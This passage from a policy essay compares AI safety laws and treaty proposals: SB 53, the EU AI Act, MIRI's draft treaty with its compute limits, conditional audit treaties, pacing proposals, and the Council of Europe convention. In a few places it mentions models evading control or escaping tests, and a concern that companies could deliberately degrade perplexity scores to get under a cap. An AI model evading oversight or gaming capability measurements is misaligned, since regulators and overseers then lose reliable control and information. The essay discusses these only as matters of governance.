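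Unlike the other two events, this one involves no attack that the companies have reported, so a definition based on harm already done cannot cover it. Models working for their developers produced knowledge that could help defenders replace weak cryptography or help an attacker read private messages.

Even a huge financial loss might not change that result. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the news. A 1% fall in an asset worth $1 trillion costs its owners $10 billion. SB 53 counts intangible property, and New York's exclusion for equity does not mention cryptocurrency, so a lawyer could argue that the loss exceeds $1 billion. But the models would also have to provide expert help with one of the listed weapons, commit an unsupervised cyberattack or other listed crime, or evade control, and supervised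 mathematical research involves none of these.

The discovery is easier to include as a future risk. If someone stole one of the models and it broke into banks without supervision, the damage from that single incident could exceed $1 billion. A developer might therefore have to consider that ability under its SB 53 safety plan, even though the discovery itself is not a reportable incident.

The EU's capability definition fits better, because its code associates abilities like finding unknown weaknesses with cyber offence. The exemption for models not yet on the market could again apply. The draft treaty's definition does not fit, because being able to weaken some cryptography is not the same as being able to destroy humanity. However, the treaty's training limits would almost certainly have prevented developers from building the models.

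The table treats the RAISE Act as if it were already in force.

| Definition | Hugging Face breach | Rise in AI-assisted attacks | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, catastrophic harm | No, too little damage | No, separate incidents and often human direction | No, no listed conduct |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, deception | Arguable, but California said no | No | No sign of deception |
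| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Probably, unless the testing exemption applies | Yes for the most capable models, not for the attackers | Probably, unless the testing exemption applies |
| EU code of practice | Yes, as a risk and probably as an incident | Yes as a risk, for developers that signed | Yes as a risk, but not as an incident |
| Draft treaty, superintelligence itself | No | No | No |
| Draft treaty, training limits | Yes | Only for models not yet trained | Yes |

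### A clear line or a flexible one

A government considering a treaty would find a numerical threshold reassuring, because it can estimate how many of its companies train models above 10^26 operations and nobody can later claim that the number means something else. But the number becomes outdated. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the wider difficulty for lawmakers, who may entrench bad policy if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait.

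California tries to deal with this through a yearly review, the first due by 1 January 2027. Its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and the legislature then decides. But the required review does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident, so the state could adjust the compute threshold every year and still leave out another incident like the Hugging Face breach.

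Other texts allow faster changes by delegating more authority. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure without the EU's legislature voting again on the Act itself. Under the draft treaty, the head of a new international agency could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, after which a council of 15 states would have to approve the change. This would keep the limits current, but a government would have to accept rules that foreigners could tighten overnight. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, a more adaptable number means more delegation and a higher sovereignty cost.

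Drafters could use general words instead of numbers, but then members would argue about what those words cover. The 1977 reading of "severe" includes significant disruption of economic resources. If an AI treaty used the same definition, a member could claim that it covered mass unemployment caused by ordinary office software. The Financial Action Task Force's mandate grew through similarly broad wording. Requiring effects to be widespread, long-lasting and severe would prevent some of these broad readings, but might also exclude a fast attack that killed thousands of people in one city.

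The right threshold also depends on what happens when someone crosses it. Arnold and Llerena argue that a simple report takes little work, so the duty to report can cover many kinds of events, while more burdensome disclosures are better suited to narrower definitions. A treaty could extend this idea by requiring a report whenever a model escaped a test or broke into someone else's system, regardless of the damage, and by allowing a halt in training only after tests had shown a specific dangerous capability. Training compute would merely determine which developers had to run the tests.

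A government could tell other countries about an escaped agent without giving up much. But if it shared a weakness in widely used cryptography, rival intelligence services could exploit the weakness before anyone repaired it. Drafters who want both kinds of report may need separate rules, so that governments share discoveries like December's with each other only after the repairs.

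## A draft treaty against superintelligence: the economic reach of training limits

An agreement limited to preventing catastrophe may still need rules on many ordinary activities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, aims only to stop members from building superintelligence or letting anyone within their borders build it. The draft has no clauses on bias, privacy or online speech, but it would require members to control AI chips, training runs and research, including those of their own armed forces and laboratories.

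The institute's researchers would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit what goes into training a model, and set the limits low because they do not know how much training would be dangerous.

### Controls on training, chips and research

The draft measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

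| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Other training above 10^22 FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities, within 120 days |
| Moving AI chips, even within a country | 14 days' notice and approval |
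| Selling AI chips to non-members | Presumption of refusal |

A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. An Executive Council would sit above it, starting with only the United States and China and deciding by consensus. Another version of the draft, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 states. In the November version, amendments would take effect as soon as the council agreed, so other treaty members could be bound by duties they had opposed.

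Inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use would help show whether chips were running existing models, which the draft allows, or training new ones. If the technical body could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The council could order an inspection of a suspected secret site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But because the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites.

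The research rules cover work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and the technical body could track where they work.

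If a state seemed to be building superintelligence, even one that had never joined the treaty, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

### What a training run at the limit costs

An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. A run of 10^24 operations would then take about 694,000 chip-hours. Sixteen chips, the most that anyone could keep without monitoring, would need almost five years. The institute estimates two years because it assumes that a less precise number format doubles the chip's speed and that the run uses 50% of that speed. Even under the slower assumptions, a company that rented 1,000 chips would finish in 29 days.

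The table uses an assumed rental price of $2 to $4 per chip-hour. The institute puts the 2025 purchase price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,250 each. Over four years of constant use, that is about 90 cents per chip-hour before electricity, buildings and staff.

| Size of run | Significance | H100-hours | Time on 16 H100s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Above this, the draft requires approval | 6,900 | 18 days | $14,000 to $28,000 |
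| 10^23 FLOP | The draft's limit for further training of existing models | 69,000 | 6 months | $140,000 to $280,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | The draft's limit for new models | 694,000 | 5 years | $1.4 million to $2.8 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's threshold for a frontier model | 69 million | 495 years | $140 million to $280 million |

California's law applies to developers who can spend over $100 million on one model. The draft treaty would ban training runs that a start-up or a well-funded university could afford, and two foreign inspectors would have to approve some runs that cost less than a car. The institute counts between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, which used three times that amount.

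### Who would be caught

The rule on clusters applies to more than AI companies. It covers three servers with eight H100s each, which would cost about $750,000 at the institute's price, if they are in the same building. It also covers every supercomputer, including those used to forecast the weather. Owners could keep using their chips for permitted work, but some small owners would have to move them to a larger data centre and connect remotely. Few individuals own this much hardware, so the rule would affect almost no hobbyists.

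The institute estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The main chip companies employ around a million people. The draft would not monitor all these people, but its research rules would affect many of their jobs. For example, the rules would restrict a chip designer's work on making the next AI chip more efficient.

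Some of the trade rules cover chips unrelated to AI. Members would need authorisation to sell non-members any chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, which includes chips for phones and many cars. A country that stayed out could have trouble supplying its car factories with chips. The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Governments normally make such decisions as part of their own trade and industrial policy.

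AI companies could still earn revenue by selling access to their existing models, but they could not train the more powerful successors that investors are paying for. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026 and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, $81 billion would pay for about 58,000 training runs at the draft's limit. Pension funds and small savers also own shares in such companies, so governments would face opposition from far outside the industry.

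### Why a training limit spreads to research

A treaty that limited only training would interfere less with the economy, but it would become less effective every year. The institute's draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is above California's threshold for a frontier model.

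Members could lower the limits to keep pace, but the monitoring would then cover more people. The 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary computers, which the researchers doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

They prefer to restrict research, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. The restriction would slow the improvement that makes wider monitoring necessary, but it would have to be very effective, since a single discovery could bring several years of progress at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress when it appeared.

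### The costs the institute concedes

The researchers accept that the agreement would:

- give up beneficial uses of more capable AI;
- end the American lead in AI;
- risk exposing secrets during verification;
- impose costs on industry and financial markets;
- create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

They do not estimate the size of these costs. They reply to the last one by arguing that the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. This comparison depends on someone building such a system soon. If nobody does, the treaty would have given governments new powers over researchers and data centres without preventing any concentration of power.

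The draft's single purpose also becomes less clear when the researchers discuss how the treaty would end. They suggest keeping the limits until alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has succeeded for years. But they add that leaders may also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. A government that wanted to lift the limits could then have to satisfy the others on jobs, which the treaty's rules never mention.

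### Audits in place of a ban

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that also sets a training threshold, but developers that cross it would face audits instead of a ban. Auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

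This would transfer much less control over economic policy than the institute's draft. Members would mainly give up the power to decide whether a particular large model may go ahead. They would probably still have to track chips to find unreported training runs, but they could keep their own policies on chip design and most AI research.

A lower threshold could make the treaty much broader. The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review start regulating at 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. At the rental prices used above, a training run at the lowest of these thresholds would cost about $1,400 to $2,800, and one at the highest would cost $14 million to $28 million.

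The treaty's effect also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti wants tests that could persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that it is safe. Britain's safety institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. If developers had to prove safety and no test could do so, the conditional treaty would in practice ban everything above its threshold, whereas many risky models might pass if regulators had to prove danger.

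### A waiting period under national law

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development, with agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the company wanted to slow down.

The proposals Anthropic's chief executive made in November are mostly for American law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace frontier AI development. He calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

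The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to develop its successors. A government agency could extend the wait. Customers could presumably still use the model, so the rule would not directly limit sales. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to wait 14 days, and has delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks.

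The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates, all of them highly uncertain:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
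| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. In the model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the real effect would be slightly larger. Most of the company's research continues during the delay.

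Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might add a year or two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

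Investors did not seem worried by the plan. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). The voluntary steps are therefore weak evidence of how markets or governments would react to a limit that seriously reduced a company's prospects.

These proposals would not move any economic policy to an international body. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should set a minimum and let American states go further in most areas. The United States could also repeal that law without any other country's approval.

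National control limits how long the delay can be. The institute estimates that if the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up more than half of that lead unless China also waited. Amodei replies that the United States can slow China in other ways, such as controls on chip exports. Lifland expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, longer than any American lead could last, and therefore favours an immediate pause in AI research and an international deal. Their disagreement about sovereignty thus comes largely from a technical disagreement about how long the safety work will take.

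### A limit on how well models predict text

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 and signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for directly limiting how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. According to Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, the limits would rise over time, and companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Downes considers the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on the limits among themselves.

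Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8 every time, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing at random among eight words. In general, perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gives the correct words, or (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

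If governments capped perplexity instead of computing, models trained with new, more efficient methods would still have to meet the same limit, so governments would have less reason to restrict research or keep lowering a threshold. But developers would have to train a model before anyone could measure its perplexity, and inspectors would need access to unreleased models.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. A company under a cap would want its model to score badly, and could easily make it worse at predicting text. Kaplan also warned that the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks.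 This can make a model much better at skills such as hacking without making it better at predicting text.

As long as companies set the limits themselves, the plan doesn't take any control over economic policy away from governments. If states wrote the limits into a treaty, they would be agreeing on how capable their companies' best products may be. They could give up a lot of control over economic policy that way, even if the treaty had no rules on chips.

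| Design | Who would decide | Economic policy moved out of national hands |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's draft | A council that starts with the United States and China | Large training runs, AI chip output and sales, and some research |
| Conditional treaty | A network of national safety institutes | Whether a model above the threshold may go ahead |
| Amodei's waiting period | The US government | None |
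| OpenAI's capability limits | AI companies, at first | None, unless a treaty adopts them |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Anthropic | None |

### When the limits should end

How much control a government gives up also depends on how long the limits last. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how earlier treaties end, including those on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer. These treaties mainly explain how an unhappy member can leave, and none of them states when members should declare the purpose achieved and end the treaty.

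Finke then rated several ways to relax a limit on training compute. A fixed end date is easy to check but has little connection to whether AI has become safe. Members could instead wait for a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. A panel of experts could judge the state of safety research more accurately, but a government that disagreed with the panel's decision would see it as a loss of sovereignty.

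The paper recommends an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider started building one.

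This gives governments much more freedom than the institute's draft, which has no end date and makes a departing state surrender its chips. It also gives a reluctant government a strong position after five years, since it could refuse both the new conditions and the extension. Finke suggests the treaty could let a smaller group of members decide. That would prevent one state from ending the limits, but a state that expected to be outside the group would have less reason to sign.

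Research would continue during those five years unless members restricted it separately, and Finke accepts that a limit on computing alone would not stop progress.

### A narrow aim with a wide reach

Critics can fairly object that the institute's draft is narrow only in purpose. It would affect trade, industrial policy, property and academic research, subjects that a catastrophe-only agreement is supposed to leave to each state. In Bagwell and Staiger's terms, it prescribes how a state reduces danger to others, and so affects many of the state's internal affairs. A broad treaty of general ethical principles might change a government's economic policy much less.

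Supporters reply that a treaty's reach should be judged against the harm it prevents. The institute's researchers argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify very costly measures, and that governments accept strict rules for nuclear power, where the risks are far smaller.

The reply depends on how much the treaty would reduce the risk. Suppose a country produces $1 trillion a year, and the treaty would cost it 2% of that for 20 years, or $400 billion in total. Suppose also that a catastrophe would destroy 50 years of output, worth $50 trillion. Ignoring growth and the value of the lives lost, the treaty is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.8 percentage points. A government that accepts the institute's 10% estimate and expects the treaty to halve the risk would expect a benefit of over six times the cost. A government that puts the total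 risk at 0.5% would refuse even a treaty that eliminated it.

Supporters have to compare the draft with lighter treaties as well as with no treaty. If a conditional treaty would cost the same country $40 billion, the institute's draft would have to lower the risk by 0.72 percentage points more than the conditional treaty would to justify the additional $360 billion. The draft might do so, because it is meant to stop AI from advancing, which audits would allow. But anyone who thinks audits would catch most dangerous models has little reason to accept the extra cost.

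The reply can therefore justify a wide reach without reducing it. Finke expects governments to care less about preserving their sovereignty the more they fear AI, much as fear of nuclear war helped governments accept nuclear inspectors. Leaving ethics and content out of the treaty would do little to make its economic controls acceptable to governments without that fear.

The institute accepts that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. It suggests building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Its recommended first steps include locating the world's AI chips and sharing the locations of large data centres. Governments could do both without limiting any training, and the information would also help them enforce a conditional treaty.

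## The Council of Europe AI convention: a broad treaty as comparison

The institute's draft has a single aim, but it would take much of a state's economic policy out of its government's control. The Council of Europe's AI treaty covers many more subjects but takes far less control away from governments. Many states have signed it, which suggests that breadth alone does not deter them.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and is the first binding international treaty on AI. It covers discrimination, privacy, democratic debate and the independence of courts, all of which a catastrophe-only agreement would leave to each state.

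### What members promise

According to the text issued by the Council of Europe (2024), each member must take measures to:

- keep the development and use of AI consistent with its human rights obligations, and protect its democratic institutions and courts;
- uphold principles such as human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and accountability;
- give people whose rights an AI system significantly affects enough information to contest a decision, and a way to complain;
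- assess and reduce the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses need a ban.

For example, if a city used AI to decide who gets housing benefit, a rejected applicant should be able to learn enough about the system to challenge the refusal. But the state must provide remedies only where its existing international obligations require them and its legal system allows them.

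Most of the duties are similarly loose. Governments must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose laws already suffice does not need to pass new ones. Governments must also "seek to ensure", where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. According to the official explanatory report, quoted in Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), no provision is intended to create new human rights.

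The treaty also delegates little authority. Each state chooses its own oversight body and reports to a conference of the members, which can make recommendations. The treaty has no inspectors or court of its own, and members settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. An amendment takes effect only if every member accepts it, and a state can leave with about three months' notice.

On Abbott and Snidal's scale, rules on how a state treats its own citizens have potentially the highest sovereignty cost. The convention's sovereignty cost is low because its parties mostly repeat promises they have already made, and no new outside body can overrule them. It may be somewhat higher for Council of Europe members, since the European Court of Human Rights could use the convention to interpret their existing obligations.

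### How negotiators loosened the text

The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated the treaty with the European Union and 11 other states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. The Council counts another 68 participants from civil society, universities and industry, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), based partly on interviews with participants, found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks.

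In 2020, a preparatory committee suggested that a framework convention, which sets out broad principles, would have advantages over a more detailed treaty, because detailed duties might be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to accept general rules. The published drafts became less specific over time. Most of the changes in the table come from Stoyanova's comparison. The wording on repression comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the December 2023 draft.

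| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Same rules for public and private actors | Each state chooses how to address the risks |
| Individual rights | Rights to see records, to have a human review a decision and to know that one is dealing with AI | General duties on states |
| Risk levels | "Significant" and "unacceptable" risks, with bans for some systems | No levels; each state considers whether it needs bans |
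| Repression | An option to condemn "documented and ongoing" use of AI for repression by some states | Concern about misuse, and opposition to repressive use, without reference to particular states |

One of the biggest disputes was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The European Commission wanted it to cover them unless a state opted out. The United States wanted to leave them out unless a state opted in, because Congress had not yet decided how to regulate them. In January 2024 the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

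The final text requires every member to address the risks from private companies, but each member can choose between applying the treaty's principles to those companies and taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these measures can be voluntary. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

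On national security, the two sides' positions were reversed. EU governments insisted on an exemption because they regard security as a matter for each state. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, would have to accept limits on their security services if they joined. The United States eventually gave way. Governments thus differed in how much sovereignty they would lose under the same clause, depending on their domestic laws and politics.

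The exemptions mean that the same technology can fall under different rules. Suppose a company sells software that recognises faces in a crowd:

- When the police use it for ordinary law enforcement, the treaty applies in full.
- When a supermarket uses it, the state must address the risks but can choose how.
- When an intelligence service uses it for national security, the state need not apply the treaty, though it is still expected to respect international human rights law.
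- When an army uses it for national defence, the treaty does not apply.
- While the company is still developing it, the treaty generally does not apply unless testing could interfere with people's rights.

### The charge that the exemptions emptied the treaty

Before the final round of talks in March 2024, about 50 organisations asked the negotiators to cover companies and governments equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. In a letter published in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve outs*, they warned that a "hollowed-out Convention" would let companies do as they like and offer people little protection from biased or manipulative systems. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) later criticised the unclear rules on the private sector, which develops and deploys much of the technology.

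The Council's parliamentary assembly shared some of these concerns. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the assembly proposed tighter limits on the security exemption and urged members, when ratifying the treaty, to apply it fully to companies.

The negotiators replied that flexibility would bring in more states. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the talks, argued that the rules had to be binding but also let governments fit them into their own laws. Many EU governments preferred broad participation to a more ambitious treaty that few countries would join. They also gave up little protection at home, because the AI Act would still bind European companies. The Council's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, called the result "a strong and balanced text", according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024).

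Stoyanova agrees that the changes lowered the level of protection, but does not think every omission weakened the treaty. For instance, the convention has no equivalent of the AI Act's "high-risk" category, which has exceptions for systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. Software that public authorities use to process asylum claims might fall under those exceptions, but the convention's general duties would still cover it.

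The critics are right that a government could comply while requiring little of its companies. But their alternative would probably have had fewer members if the five states had carried out their threat. Whether the compromise was worthwhile depends on how many states accept the treaty as binding and what they change as a result.

### 21 signatures, one ratification

As of December 2026, the treaty is not in force. By late October, 20 states and the European Union had signed it, according to the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 members, so the signatures cover 47 states, about a quarter of the UN's membership.

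| Region | Signatories | Ratifications |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and the South Caucasus | The EU, Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | The EU, on 15 May 2026 |
| North America | Canada, United States | None |
| Latin America | Uruguay | None |
| Asia and the Middle East | Israel, Japan | None |
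| Africa and Oceania | None | None |

Five signatories, including at least three Council member states, must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The EU is not a member state, so it does not count toward those three. At least four more ratifications are needed. Even if four states had ratified immediately after the October count, the waiting period would have delayed entry into force until February 2027.

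The delay is not extraordinary. The Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime had the same ratification threshold and took more than two and a half years to enter into force, although it had four ratifications at a comparable point.

The one ratification is also weak evidence that governments will accept new duties. The European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. But EU officials had negotiated on the understanding that compliance with the AI Act would satisfy the treaty.

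### The five states that objected to covering companies

All five governments that had threatened to stay out signed the revised text, but none has ratified it.

| State | Signed | Leader at the time | Position since |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 September 2024 | Joe Biden | Ratification highly unlikely under Donald Trump, according to Hoxtell |
| United Kingdom | 5 September 2024 | Keir Starmer | Ministers gave no date for ratification in February or June 2026 |
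| Israel | 5 September 2024 | Benjamin Netanyahu | Not ratified |
| Canada | 11 February 2025 | Justin Trudeau | Not ratified |
| Japan | 11 February 2025 | Shigeru Ishiba | Not ratified |

A senior Biden official told the Financial Times that the United States was committed to AI that supports human rights and democratic values (relayed in Proto Thema's *Financial Times USA UK and EU to sign agreement on AI standards*, 2024). The administration also saw the treaty as a tool in its rivalry with China. Trump then rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and his government has rejected global governance of AI. The United States is still listed as a signatory, but its signature reflects the views of the previous administration.

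Britain has changed its position less. Shabana Mahmood, then lord chancellor, called the convention "a major step" when she signed it, according to the Law Gazette. Asked in June 2026 when Britain would ratify, a minister replied that the treaty was "flexible", created no new human rights obligations and gave states broad discretion over how to carry it out, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even with so little to implement, Britain had not ratified the treaty almost two years after signing it.

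The five governments' change of position still counts against the claim that breadth by itself drives states away. The treaty continued to cover discrimination, privacy and democracy, but they signed once they could choose how to deal with companies. The negotiators made a broad agreement easier to join by loosening its duties, just as a less demanding ethics clause makes joining easier for Q in the example of the three states.

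This shows that a treaty's breadth and the sovereignty it requires states to give up can vary separately, but a broad treaty with demanding rules might not attract the same states. The threats may have been partly a bargaining tactic. Signing a treaty also commits a government to much less than ratifying it, so while the evidence so far is that governments will sign a broad treaty with light duties, it is not yet clear whether many will agree to be bound by it.

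### Who stayed out, and who could not join

Four of the Council's member states have not signed: Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. Six of the non-member states that took part in the talks have not signed either: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. None of the ten appears to have given a public reason, so their absence cannot be attributed to the treaty's breadth. Some may consider the treaty a low priority.

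China, India and Russia did not take part in the negotiations. The Council had expelled Russia in 2022 after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. States that did not negotiate the treaty cannot join until it is in force. They then need an invitation from the Council's Committee of Ministers and the consent of every existing member, so any one member could keep China out. Brazil, South Korea, Ghana and several other countries have expressed interest in becoming observers in the Council's AI work.

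Most countries have therefore had no chance to accept or refuse the treaty. The signatures cover 47 of the 57 states that negotiated it, or 82%. That participation is high, but these states already had much in common. Burić described the treaty as a standard for states on different continents "which share the same values", according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI*.

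A worldwide agreement could not assume that its members share such values. The convention requires members to protect the separation of powers and judicial independence from misuse of AI. Norway can accept that easily, but China would find it much harder, even without inspections, because its ruling party rejects the separation of powers as a principle. Supporters of a catastrophe-only agreement can fairly argue that they need China as a member and could not persuade it to join with this text.

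Negotiators could try to make a worldwide text even more general, but Hoxtell doubts that UN efforts, which span a wider range of political systems, will produce meaningful AI regulation soon. States that disliked the strict standards in the Council's cybercrime convention promoted a weaker alternative at the UN, and the same could happen with AI.

The exemptions are also a problem for those who want to leave values out of AI agreements. Even governments that agreed on human rights and democracy kept national defence, security work and most research on unreleased systems outside the treaty. Limits meant to prevent loss of control over AI would have to cover all three. A catastrophe-only agreement would remove the clauses these governments could agree on and need commitments from them in the areas they exempted.

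## From Bletchley to the UN Global Dialogue: which states accepted what

Most countries had no chance to join the Council of Europe's treaty, and nobody offered its signatories a narrower one for comparison. The AI summits and UN meetings since 2023 are better evidence of how scope affects acceptance, because their subjects varied and many of the same governments had to respond each time. If the argument for a catastrophe-only agreement is right, governments that guard their sovereignty should accept texts about catastrophic risk and avoid texts that also cover jobs, inequality and ethics.

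| Text or meeting | Scope | Who accepted | Notable absences or refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Mainly frontier AI risks, but also rights, bias and privacy | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Russia did not attend |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 21 May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 10 countries and the EU | China |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Severe risks in detail, plus innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil, Ireland |
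| Paris statement, February 2025 | Access, jobs, energy, market concentration, rights and safety | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | All non-military AI | The General Assembly, unanimously | The United States later opposed the panel |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Seven themes, mostly access and growth | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Türkiye, Nigeria, South Africa |
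| Security Council briefing, 23 September 2026 | Frontier AI risks | No text to accept | The United States rejected any new governance structure |

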